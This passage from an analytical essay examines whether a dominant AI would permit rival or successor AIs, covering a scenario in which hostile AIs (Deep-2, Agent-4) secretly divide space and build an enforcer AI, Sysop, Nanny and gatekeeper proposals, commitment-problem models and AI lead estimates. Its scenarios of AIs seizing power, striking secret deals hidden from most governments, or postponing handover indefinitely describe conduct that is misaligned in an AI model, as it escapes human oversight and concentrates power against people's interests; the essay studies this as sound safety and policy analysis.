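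Elara-3 and its human allies keep Earth and a quarter of space, Deep-2 gets half of space, and Agent-4 gets the remaining quarter. The two hostile AIs would probably lose a war, so their strength does not justify such a large share. But they can bargain harder because, unlike Elara-3, they do not care about the people a war would kill.

Each side also needs to know that the other will keep the bargain if it later becomes much stronger. For several months in 2028, the countries that signed the treaty keep about 90 per cent of the world's AI compute shut down while factories produce chips that can run only Consensus-1, a new AI that the three AIs designed to enforce both the public treaty and the secret division of space. By the end of the year, Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips. Only the highest levels of the American government know about the secret division. The Chinese government,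 which trusted Deep-2, later falls, and a US-led world government takes over.

In this scenario, several powerful AIs stop one another from taking everything, and humanity survives, unlike in the race ending of *AI 2027*. But they do it by putting one system, Consensus-1, in charge of enforcement, and that system comes close to Bostrom's definition of a singleton. The author tried other endings, including one without Consensus-1, and found problems with each. He could not tell whether the problems came from the nature of such bargains or from his own lack of imagination.

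Kokotajlo found the story a bit too fast and too optimistic. He thought the United States might have kept racing and won everything, or a world war might have followed. The author says he is more hopeful about alignment than his colleagues, and he let the deal hold largely because its collapse would have been harder to model.

### Why some people prefer many AIs

In *Plural AI*, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) considers concentrated power the greatest risk from AI. He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and grew up hearing family stories about its government's lies. He compares AI to the printing press and the internet rather than to nuclear weapons, and recalls that in 1501 Pope Alexander VI wanted full control of the presses because they could spread evils as well as useful books.

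Naam wants several companies with closed models to compete with each other and with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. People who run critical infrastructure could then use capable AI to make their systems more secure. He expects break-ins to get worse for a while, because attackers adapt quickly, but thinks defence has the advantage in the long run. He would also like developers to use each other's AIs to check their own models.

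In a separate essay, Naam puts the burden of proof on those who think AI is too dangerous to spread widely. He argues that plural societies have a long record of resilience, while the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments. It is reasonable to ask for evidence, but the historical record covers technologies that people had to operate and that could not design better versions of themselves.

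A world of many AIs also gives people a chance to recover from mistakes. If the first powerful AI turns out badly but does not control everything, people can study what went wrong and do better with the next, whereas a singleton might allow only one attempt. Alignment researchers in 2015 would hardly have known how to align GPT-4, because almost nobody had foreseen that kind of system. Developers learned how to make it behave reasonably well by working with earlier models.

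The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare a world with one dominant AI to a world with many. They suppose that each new AI has a ten per cent chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If one AI defeats all the others, there is a ten per cent chance that it is aligned, whereas if a large number survive, about ten per cent of them will be. They tentatively prefer the world of many AIs, because the aligned ones could speak up for people, and people could join a coalition as small states do. But they add that if the AIs were likely to fight each other for a long time, people might become casualties, and gambling on one AI could be safer.

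The result in their example depends on how many aligned AIs are needed to keep humanity safe. The example assumes 100 equally powerful AIs, each with an independent ten per cent chance of being aligned. If at least five must be aligned, humanity's chance of safety is about 98 per cent. If at least 20 must be, the chance falls to 0.2 per cent, far below the ten per cent chance with a single AI.

The AIs' chances of being aligned may not be independent either. If companies copy each other's training methods, one flaw could affect every model, and having many AIs would be little better than having one. Unequal power makes matters worse. In the extreme case, the aligned tenth of the thousand weaker systems would together hold 1 per cent of the world's compute.

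An aligned minority could also lose ground over time, because it cannot use the resources it spends on people for growth. Suppose it grows by 9 per cent a year and a rival with no interest in people grows by 10 per cent. If they start equal, the rival will have 2.5 times as many resources after a century and about 96 times as many after five centuries. Treaties could restrain the rival only if somebody enforced them.

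### More holders, more chances of disaster

A reader of Naam's essay replied that diversity is not automatically good, giving the example of a world with a wide variety of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. If one bad actor is enough to cause a catastrophe, every additional holder of a dangerous AI adds to the risk. Suppose each holder has a 1 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, deliberately or by accident. With ten independent holders, the yearly risk is almost 10 per cent, and with a hundred it is 63 per cent.

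Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example assumes a few good AIs can protect everyone, whereas this calculation assumes a few bad holders can ruin everyone. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on how well defence works. The world can tolerate some hostile AIs if aligned ones can find and contain them, much as police contain most criminals. But defenders would have to counter every new weapon, and capable AIs might keep inventing more.

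The AI Futures Project's scenario argues that aligned and hostile AIs each have advantages. An aligned AI can tell the truth about itself and count on human help, including human computing power. A hostile AI can break laws, act without permission, and concentrate on whichever kind of attack is hardest to stop. In the scenario, the hostile AIs would have won with more time before Elara-3 overtook them.

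Stopping people from building new weapons might require close surveillance of laboratories and data centres everywhere. Whoever ran that surveillance would have the concentrated power that advocates of plural AI want to avoid. A stronger AI that policed the weaker ones would raise the same problem, since it could use its power against anyone. Several states or AIs might run the surveillance jointly, perhaps with encryption to limit what each could see, but such proposals still lack detail.

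Governments may have less choice about the spread of AI than this debate suggests. An analysis published by the American research organisation RAND describes millions of models, agents and applications spreading faster than any government can track. It calls them a distributed superintelligence because together they can do things that no single model can. This resembles Drexler's world of services, except that much of it is outside anyone's control, and rules for a few leading companies do not cover it.

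Some people who fear the spread of more advanced AI still favour open access to today's models. They would not extend that access to AI that could design new superweapons or quickly build a more powerful successor. Naam similarly says he would reconsider his preference for having many AIs if he really believed that a model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction.

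## The case that a dominant AI could let others rise

A dominant AI might be able to suppress every other system and still leave most of them alone. Several writers have imagined building such an AI deliberately, usually to stop people from building something worse. They differ over whether it would permit systems that stay much weaker, equals that could resist it, or a successor that takes its place.

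### An operating system for the Solar System

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described a "Sysop", a superintelligent AI that acts as an operating system for all the matter in the Solar System. It would do almost anything people asked, including making them superintelligent, but it would refuse to kill anyone, give anyone more than their share of resources, or copy a person's mind into a computer against their will. Yudkowsky called it "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself".

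Yudkowsky developed the idea partly in response to Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people live as software in many independent communities. He saw two problems with such a world. If every new AI founded a community with its own rules, one would eventually turn out to be an aggressor and take over everyone who lacked strong defences. If defences were impregnable, nobody could rescue the inhabitants of a community whose rulers tortured them. Under a Sysop, communities could still choose most of their own rules, but none could attack its neighbours or abuse its members.

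In Yudkowsky's sketch, the Sysop wouldn't need to own much. Each of the six billion people then alive could claim an equal share of the Solar System. Anyone who created a new person would have to give them enough resources to live on, so that people could not copy themselves into poverty. Owners could do what they liked with their matter, but if they tried, for example, to turn it into a laser aimed at someone's house, their controls would stop working. The Sysop's power would come from controlling what people could do with their property, so its share of compute would be a poor measure of its dominance.

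A Sysop therefore allows weaker minds, including superintelligent ones, but not equals, because even an upgraded inhabitant would act through controls that the Sysop could switch off.

It is less clear whether a Sysop would allow a replacement. Yudkowsky thought the first friendly superintelligence, not its programmers, should decide whether there would be a Sysop, using moral principles and whatever facts it discovered. If it found that nobody can trust a single entity with so much power, the same principles would lead it to support many independent civilisations. So a Sysop might step back, but only if it reached that conclusion itself. Yudkowsky was comfortable with this because he thought power corrupts people for evolutionary reasons that need not apply to an AI. That addresses only part of the worry, since an AI could have bad goals from the start.

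### A guardian with a deadline

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a guardian that would eventually leave. It would be more intelligent than humans by about as much as humans are more intelligent than apes, and it would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge force of robots. It would delay the Singularity, the upheaval that many futurists expect once AI far exceeds human intelligence, until people had worked out how to make it go well.

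The Nanny would have a mandate to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel admitted was somewhat arbitrary. Until then, strong inhibitions would stop it from changing its goals, raising its own intelligence quickly, or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance.

This proposal includes a plan to replace the Nanny from the beginning. For 200 years, though, the Nanny would allow no equals, because it would have to prevent any technology that threatened its other tasks. Goertzel used this lack of equals to answer the objection that any AI would seek resources and power. He thought the objection applied to AIs competing with others of similar strength, and the Nanny would have no such competitors.

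Meeting the handover deadline would be difficult because the Nanny must let somebody develop a more intelligent AI, which is the kind of technology it exists to hold back. At some point it would have to stop intervening in that work. The mandate also requires only that the successor be more intelligent, so a hostile AI could qualify.

A condition such as "when humanity is ready" would avoid handing power to whatever existed on the final day, but someone would have to judge when it was met. If the Nanny were the judge, it could postpone its departure forever without breaking its instructions. Alignment Forum's *Nanny AI* describes fixed-term and conditional delays, as well as a permanent one. Goertzel's later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also discusses a Nanny that would prevent the Singularity forever and so never give way to a successor.

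Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a fully friendly AI. Goertzel thought the Nanny was much easier, because its designers would not have to keep its goals stable while it rewrote itself into something vastly more intelligent. He has a point about the first 200 years, but the successor would have to be more intelligent than the Nanny, so the handover brings back the problem the Nanny was supposed to postpone.

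### A gatekeeper that blocks only superintelligence

The physicist Max Tegmark described a more limited ruler, the gatekeeper, in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises it as a superintelligence that interferes only as much as necessary to prevent the creation of another. People live among helper robots slightly less intelligent than themselves, and some merge with machines, but technological progress is permanently blocked.

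The gatekeeper would leave weaker AIs freer than the Nanny would, since it would not be tasked with ending disease or scarcity. But it would never allow an equal or a replacement. Even minimal interference could mean monitoring every home computer, if a single one were enough to build a superintelligence.

In another of Tegmark's twelve scenarios, several superintelligences live peacefully beside people because everyone respects property rights. This would need either an enforcer, which would again be something like the Sysop, or owners strong enough to defend themselves.

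### Tolerance between agents with different values

An AI might also leave others alone because it cares how it treats them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers this possibility in his 2024 essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. One essay, *Being nicer than Clippy*, is named after an imagined AI that wants only to make paperclips. Carlsmith objects both to Clippy's taste for paperclips and to its disregard for everyone else's boundaries. People with very different aims often live together by respecting one another's lives, property and freedom, and he thinks people should want to treat other kinds of mind the same way.

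Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* examines a common argument for keeping power away from AIs. If a small difference in values leads to a nearly worthless future once a powerful agent pursues those values to the limit, it is dangerous to let any AI with slightly different values take charge. But other people also have slightly different values, so anyone who fully accepts the argument has a reason to keep power from them too.

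The same reasoning would make a dominant AI suspicious of nearly every successor, including one it built itself. An AI with the tolerance Carlsmith describes would be less suspicious. It could live beside weaker neighbours and, in principle, equals, and it wouldn't regard a future shaped by someone else as worthless. But it could respect its neighbours' boundaries and still refuse to hand over power, and it could defend itself against a neighbour that did not return its tolerance.

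### Permission that the leader can take back

Suppose a dominant AI lets a newcomer grow from 1 per cent of the world's compute to 60 per cent, but keeps a switch that can turn the newcomer off. The newcomer is now stronger but hasn't replaced the dominant AI, which still decides whether it runs. The dominant AI allows a replacement only when it gives up the switch or lets the switch stop working. From then on, its own safety depends on how the newcomer behaves.

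Political scientists call this difficulty a *commitment problem*. James Fearon argued in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) that two states may fight even when both would prefer some peaceful bargain, because one could not be trusted to keep it. Robert Powell's *War as a commitment problem* (2006) showed that a large, rapid shift in power can cause such a war even if each side knows the other's strength and aims.

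For example, a leader and a rival might compete for a prize worth 1. If they fight today, the leader wins with probability 0.95. If the leader lets the rival grow and they fight later, that probability falls to 0.5. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

Suppressing the rival now is worth 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 to the leader. Once the rival has grown, it can expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from a fight, so it will not accept less than 0.4 in a settlement, which leaves the leader at most 0.6. Since 0.85 is more than 0.6, the leader suppresses the rival now.

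In general, let the leader's chance of winning be *p₁* today and *p₂* after the rival has grown, and let the costs of a fight be *c* for the leader and *d* for the rival. Suppression is worth *p₁* − *c*, and the best later settlement is worth *p₂* + *d*. Suppression therefore pays whenever

*p₁* − *p₂* > *c* + *d*.

In the example, the leader's chance drops by 0.45 and the combined costs are 0.2.

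Both sides would do better than by fighting today if the leader kept 0.9 of the prize and the rival took 0.1. The leader would gain 0.05. The rival would gain 0.15, because a fight today is worth 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05 to it. The rival would gladly promise to accept 0.1, but the leader knows that once the rival had grown, it could get at least 0.4 by threatening to fight.

The calculation also explains why a dominant AI might tolerate neighbours that can grow only a little. If the rival could reduce the leader's chance to no lower than 0.8, a later settlement would be worth up to 0.9 to the leader, more than the 0.85 from suppression. Capping other systems' intelligence, as in the gatekeeper scenario, removes much of the leader's reason to attack them, but it also prevents any of them from becoming a successor.

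The example leaves out several things that could make permission more attractive. It puts the whole prize in the future, but a leader might enjoy its position for a long time before the rival catches up. If the leader held the whole prize until then, and that period accounted for at least 62.5 per cent of its total value, waiting would be at least as good as attacking. The rival might also create new wealth. If its growth made the prize 42 per cent larger, and the costs of fighting grew in proportion, a 0.6 share would again be worth 0.85.

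Other simplifications make permission look better than it may be. The leader could get at most 0.6 from a grown rival, and might get only 0.4 if the rival bargained hard. The example also assumes that there are only two sides, that both know the odds, and that one fight settles the matter for good. A leader with a thousand weaker neighbours would have to consider how they might unite against it, and suppressing one might frighten the others into doing so.

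Finally, the leader in the example cares only about its own share. Carlsmith's essays suggest how this might change. Suppose the leader gives the rival's share a fixed fraction of the weight it gives its own. With the later division of 0.6 to 0.4, permission becomes the better choice once that fraction exceeds about 56 per cent. A slight preference for tolerance would not be enough here, though it could be decisive if the rival were likely to grow less. A real leader's calculation can also give a different result, as the American atomic monopoly showed.

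### Promises from whoever will be stronger

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the United States could assure its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Without that assurance, those adversaries might attack before the United States gained a decisive strategic advantage. In this case the weaker states fear a leader pulling away, while in the worked example the leader fears a rival catching up. Peace in both cases depends on a promise from whoever will be stronger later, so a dominant AI would want a promise from its successor, and its weaker neighbours would want one from the dominant AI.

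In Patell and Guest's model, the state that will gain the advantage is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival doesn't know which. The state can make a gesture that requires a sacrifice, and the rival then decides whether to start a war. Suppose each side would lose 10 in a war and an aggressive state would gain 50 from domination.

One possible gesture is *tying hands*, which means arranging to suffer a penalty for breaking a promise. In this example the penalty must be at least 50. An aggressive state would usually accept the penalty too, because refusing would bring war, so accepting it doesn't reveal what a state wants. But the penalty would remove the aggressive state's reason to break its promise. Such a state would refuse, and so reveal its aims, only if it preferred an immediate war to holding an advantage it could not use.

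A penalty that large is hard to find. States that make public promises normally risk their reputation, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to gain. Foreign governments punish broken promises in later dealings, but a country with overwhelming power might not need those dealings. Patell and Guest use the term *power shift problem* for the possibility that a penalty that looks serious today may look trivial to a state that AI has made far richer and stronger.

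*Sunk costs*, which a state pays whatever it does later, work even less well. An aggressive state could spend 20 on a show of goodwill, then dominate its rival and still gain 30. A payment of more than 60 would deter it, but a restrained state would refuse to pay that much too, because war would cost it only 10.

A state's intentions may also change between making the promise and gaining the advantage. New leaders take office, and existing ones may become more ambitious as domination comes within reach. Patell and Guest call this the *type shift problem*. If losing its independence would be ten times as bad for the rival as a war, the rival should accept a promise only if the chance of such a change is 10 per cent or less.

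Some uncertainty among rivals helps the leader. They may doubt that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that this country will get one, or that it would use one against them. If they think each step has a 50 per cent chance of happening once the previous ones have, they would estimate a 12.5 per cent chance of losing their independence, which is enough to justify war in this example. If reassurance reduced the probability of the last step to 30 per cent, the overall chance would fall to 7.5 per cent and they would wait. Patell and Guest therefore think that imperfect measures could be useful in practice, though they would probably fail against rivals who were certain of the danger.

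### Escrow, shields and automatic penalties

A leader could back a promise by placing valuable assets in *escrow*, where a third party holds them and the leader loses them if it breaks the promise. Patell and Guest suggest computer chips, because another country could house them while the owner kept using them remotely. If the owner attacked someone, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

Suppose the leader had 90 per cent of the world's compute and put half its chips in escrow. If the hosts destroyed those chips after an attack, the leader would still have 82 per cent of the remaining compute. If the weaker systems could seize and use them, its share would fall to 45 per cent. Escrow is therefore much more powerful when the hosts can use the chips they confiscate, but this also gives them a reason to invent a violation.

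To take the assets back by force, the leader would have to attack the hosts and its intended victim at the same time, which is harder than attacking the victim alone. If the assets are due back on a set date, an aggressive leader could wait until it had them before attacking. But if weaker systems are catching up, a delay of a few years may be all they need.

*Active shields* are weapons that work only in response to an attack. Drexler suggested them in *Engines of Creation* (1986), and Patell and Guest consider how they might prevent a first strike. Others would have to verify that the shields had this limit, and that the leader had no large arsenal of ordinary weapons. The owner might try to trigger its own shields by faking an attack, and an enemy might try to hide a real attack from them. A weapon that shuts down when it crosses a border is easier to trust, because it only has to detect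 its own location.

With *automatic degradation*, an attack by the leader would trigger damage to its own assets. For example, a detector might cut the power to the leader's military data centres. Patell and Guest compare this with the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return after a formal complaint unless the Security Council voted to continue the relief. An override like that vote protects against mistakes, but a powerful leader might find a way to use it. Without an override, a detector with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each year would have an 87 per cent chance of at least one during the Nanny's 200 years.

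Patell and Guest consider all three mechanisms speculative and think it very unlikely that the United States would accept them today. A dominant AI might have even less reason to accept them, because it would no longer need anyone's agreement. Its neighbours would have the best chance of getting these safeguards before it became dominant.

### A guarantee that has to outlive its first holder

The strongest kind of promise, which Patell and Guest call a *foreclosure guarantee*, makes the forbidden action impossible or nearly so. A developer might build AI systems that lack the abilities needed to overpower other countries, or systems that have those abilities but refuse to use them, whatever their operators ask.

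Building safe systems is difficult because capabilities that are useful for medicine or engineering can also produce weapons, and nobody yet knows how to make an AI reliably refuse harmful requests. Verification is difficult too, because outsiders would need to know that the systems they could see were safe and that no others were hidden. Even an inspected system might not stay safe, because anyone with its weights can often remove its trained refusals cheaply.

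A guarantee also has to carry over to later AIs, because a system that will not attack anyone might still help design one that will. Patell and Guest consider a chain in which each system agrees to help build the next only if the next has the same guarantee. This protection fails if any system in the chain lacks the guarantee. If each new generation had a 1 per cent chance of losing it, the chance that it had been lost would pass 10 per cent at the eleventh generation, and the rival in the earlier example would no longer accept the promise.

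A guarantee that reliably passed through many generations would create its own danger, because the developers could find it very hard to correct. They might preserve a badly worded principle along with a good one, and someone else could use the same technique to make an oppressive rule permanent.

### From a state to an AI

Some of the proposals for states depend on human institutions. Patell and Guest suggest giving the US Congress more control over decisions to use force, but they notice a gap in a 2014 bill, which defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. An attack by AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and last only an afternoon. Such rules could still restrain the people who operate a dominant AI, but they would do little to restrain an AI that had escaped their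 control.

The proposals that change the AI itself apply more directly here. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how developers want their systems to behave. A developer could likewise instruct an AI to respect weaker systems or to give way to a successor under stated conditions, though this would work only to the extent that training made the AI follow the instruction.

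An AI's goals might also be easier to examine than a government's. No one can directly read the intentions of a government's leaders, and an election can change the government's goals within a day. If weaker systems could read a dominant AI's goals accurately, they would not need to guess whether it was restrained by looking at the sacrifices it made to show restraint. They would still have to establish that all its copies had the same goals and that nobody would change them after the inspection.

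Inspection could also help a dominant AI. While it was still stronger, it could examine a possible successor and refuse to let it grow if it didn't like what it found. In the worked example, the leader needed a promise of at least 0.85 of the prize, which the rival had no way to make believable. A successor with suitable goals that it could not change later could keep such a promise even after it became stronger.

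That solution depends on the leader understanding a system that will eventually be more capable than itself. If the leader misreads the successor's goals, locking them in makes the mistake permanent. Keeping the power to intervene would protect the leader against such an error, but the successor would then hold its position only as long as the leader allowed.

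## How far a leader pulls ahead before rivals catch up

Whether a leader has to bargain with its rivals depends on how close behind they are and whether the distance is growing. Forecasters usually express that distance as a *lag*, which is how long a follower takes to reach the leader's current ability. If ability doubles at a steady rate and the follower takes the same path as the leader, only later, then the leader's ability is 2^(*L*/*D*) times the follower's, where *L* is the lag and *D* is the doubling time.

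| Doubling time | One-month lag | Three-month lag | Seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 month | 2 | 8 | 128 |
| A quarter of a month | 16 | 4,096 | 268 million |

Halving the doubling time squares the ratio if the lag stays the same.

### When progress feeds on itself

Steady doubling assumes that better AI makes further progress neither easier nor harder. A more general model is

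d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^(1 + *f*),

where *A* is ability, *c* reflects a developer's chips, staff and methods, and *f* is the strength of the feedback. When *f* is zero, growth is exponential and the ratio between leader and follower stays fixed. When *f* is above zero, each doubling takes less time than the one before and the ratio grows. Below zero, each doubling takes longer and the ratio shrinks towards 1. Growth proportional to the square root of ability is the case *f* = −1/2.

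In the model, *A*^(−*f*) changes at a constant rate. If *f* is positive, *A*^(−*f*) falls to zero on a definite date, when ability would become infinite. If the leader is *T* months from that date and a follower is *L* months behind the leader, the leader's ability is (1 + *L*/*T*)^(1/*f*) times the follower's. This ratio grows without limit as *T* approaches zero.

For example, if *f* is 1/6, the lag is three months and the leader's first doubling takes about a year, the leader starts 1.2 times as capable as the follower. It is 1.5 times as capable after five years, 7 times after eight years and about 310 times after eight and a half. Most of the gap opens at the end, so a long period of close competition is weak evidence that the race will stay close.

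Algorithms and chips have limits, and the leader will slow down as it nears them. If the follower can still improve, it then catches up. A leader with strong feedback may therefore have a large advantage only for a while. Whether that is long enough depends on how quickly it can attack and how quickly others can defend themselves.

This assumes that both developers have the same *c*. If the leader has more chips, a gap can persist even when a head start would fade. With *f* = −1/2 and twice the follower's *c*, the leader ends up four times as capable, however late the follower began. When *f* is zero, the same advantage makes the ratio of their capabilities grow forever. For a dominant system with most of the world's compute, the compute advantage may matter more than having started first.

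### Returns to AI research

Forecasters usually estimate *f* from *r*, the number of times AI software doubles in quality when the total research effort so far doubles. If AIs do all the research and their effort is proportional to their ability, then *f* = 1 − 1/*r*. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made this number central to *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden used values of *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The median gives *f* = 1/6, as in the example above, while the lowest value gives *f* = −1.5 and the highest gives about 0.7. They guessed that fully automating AI research had about a 60 per cent chance of producing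 more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of producing more than ten.

The range includes values above and below 1, so a lead could grow or shrink. The range is hard to narrow using the history of AI research, because the number of researchers and the compute for their experiments grew together, and their contributions are difficult to separate.

Automating researchers does not make their chips run faster. Suppose an improvement takes 100 days, with 60 spent on coding and analysis and 40 on waiting for training runs. If AI makes the coding and analysis ten times faster, the work takes 46 days, a speed-up of 2.2 times. Even if coding and analysis took no time at all, the speed-up would be only 2.5 times. Better researchers could reduce the waiting somewhat by designing smaller experiments or needing fewer of them, but a final training run would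 still take time.

*My picture of the present in AI* uses similar reasoning to estimate that making engineers 1.6 times as fast makes overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. This is because engineering is only part of the labour, experiments also need compute, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of progress. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled an individual researcher's output, on standard economic assumptions and if the code was as good as before. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

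Human judgement is another bottleneck. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but is much weaker at choosing which goals to pursue. As long as that is true, people have to choose the goals, and adding more copies of Claude will not remove the bottleneck.

### Acceleration inside one leading company

The best measurement of this feedback so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had access to Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They were confident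 that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

In informal polls, individual employees with the newest internal model gave far higher figures, estimating that they worked at up to 12 times their normal speed. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, but bottlenecks would produce a large difference between personal and company-wide speed-ups.

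METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. The index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real gains, and progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Outsiders cannot fully examine the case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

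A positive *f* would double the pace, but a one-off increase in *c* could look the same. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures of AI capability it tested. The acceleration apparently came from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Rivals can copy an invention like that, and then everyone moves faster. Only acceleration that continues as the models improve, without a new invention each time, would show that AI research had become self-reinforcing.

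### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models are the easiest followers to measure because anyone can download and test them. For each open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) looked up when a public closed model had first matched its score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

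Kimi had been only 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier. A follower falls another day behind every day until it releases a better model, so any single figure depends partly on the date of measurement. Over a longer period, the lag has shown no clear trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Epoch AI describes the four-month gap as similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

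The lag is longer for hacking. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap for slightly older models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not, so the private results may be closer to the real gap.

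We can convert these lags into ratios using the time it takes for the length of software tasks that AI can finish to double. Estimates of this doubling time have ranged from seven months down to about three and a half. At those rates, a model 93 days ahead could handle tasks 1.4 to 1.8 times as long, and one six and a half months ahead could handle tasks 1.9 to 3.6 times as long. Ratios of index scores don't measure relative capability, so Claude Fable 5.2's score of 368 on Raschka's index, against 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, does not mean that Claude is 9 per cent more capable.

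The gap between first and second place is smaller than the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model. On another index, nearly every leading Western developer ranks between Anthropic's best public model and the open-weight model Kimi, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

### What helps followers catch up

Followers do not have to repeat all the leader's work, because they can train a model on a better model's answers, a technique called *distillation*. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives this as one reason why catching up is easier than leading. Distillation also limits how much feedback can help the leader. If rivals can copy any public model within four months, and the leader releases its models three months after finishing them, the lag will be about seven months whatever the value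 of *f*.

Leading developers have begun to make their models harder to copy. Anthropic described stronger protections against distillation in October 2026, and several developers now hide their models' full reasoning, which is especially useful for training rival models. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that these defences, together with tighter American control of chip rentals in Asia, could widen the Chinese lag, now three to six months, to as much as nine months.

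Theft is quicker than distillation because it copies the weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which AI companies are generally thought to reach level 2 or 3, while only level 5 would stop the most determined attacks by a well-resourced state. A thief still needs the chips and skill to run the model and improve it. If the victim has a higher *c*, the gap will start to widen again right after the theft.

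Ideas can leak more easily than weights, because people can pass them on in conversation. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report partly by saying that explaining the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" to go faster. That is plausible if much of the lead consists of methods, and Kaplan published figures that suggest it does. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any further training, but their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 also had nearly equal losses, but scored 127 and 142.5. The main difference was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises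 tasks and is rewarded for success.

A follower that learns the method may need few chips to use it. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, about 32,000 of them could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. That is more operations than most of 2026's Claude models needed, and the chips would make up 0.2 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In the extreme case, one of the thousand weaker systems would need about five years for the same run, but twenty working together would need three months.

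The LessWrong user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, saw this as bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring large data centres. Another user replied that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, so the strongest may have used more. The calculation also covers only the final training run, not the many experiments needed to find the right method. A follower can skip those experiments only if it gets the method from someone else.

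A rival with the method and the chips may still fail to catch up. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that a shortage of advanced chips and memory holds China back, and that its abundant electricity cannot make up for it. She cites an estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic will use 55 per cent of their compute for training after the pretraining stage by late 2026, up from 5 per cent in early 2024. Chinese companies have less compute for this training and still buy some of the specialised data from others. Few researchers are taking American methods home to China. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

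### Hidden models and money

Public comparisons leave out models a leader has not released. Kaplan's charts include three internal Claude models from August, September and November 2026, and the November model scores well above Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Keeping a model private slows rivals because they cannot distil it. The leader can still use it for research, but gives up the income from selling it.

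Followers have unreleased models too. OpenAI's chart includes one from November. If both companies hold their models back for the same length of time, the lag between their public models is close to the real one. The public figures are most misleading when a leader keeps its best work private and a follower releases everything immediately, as open-weight developers may do.

Income matters because it pays for the next generation of chips. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. If customers and investors all preferred the best model, the leader could buy more compute and raise its *c* further.

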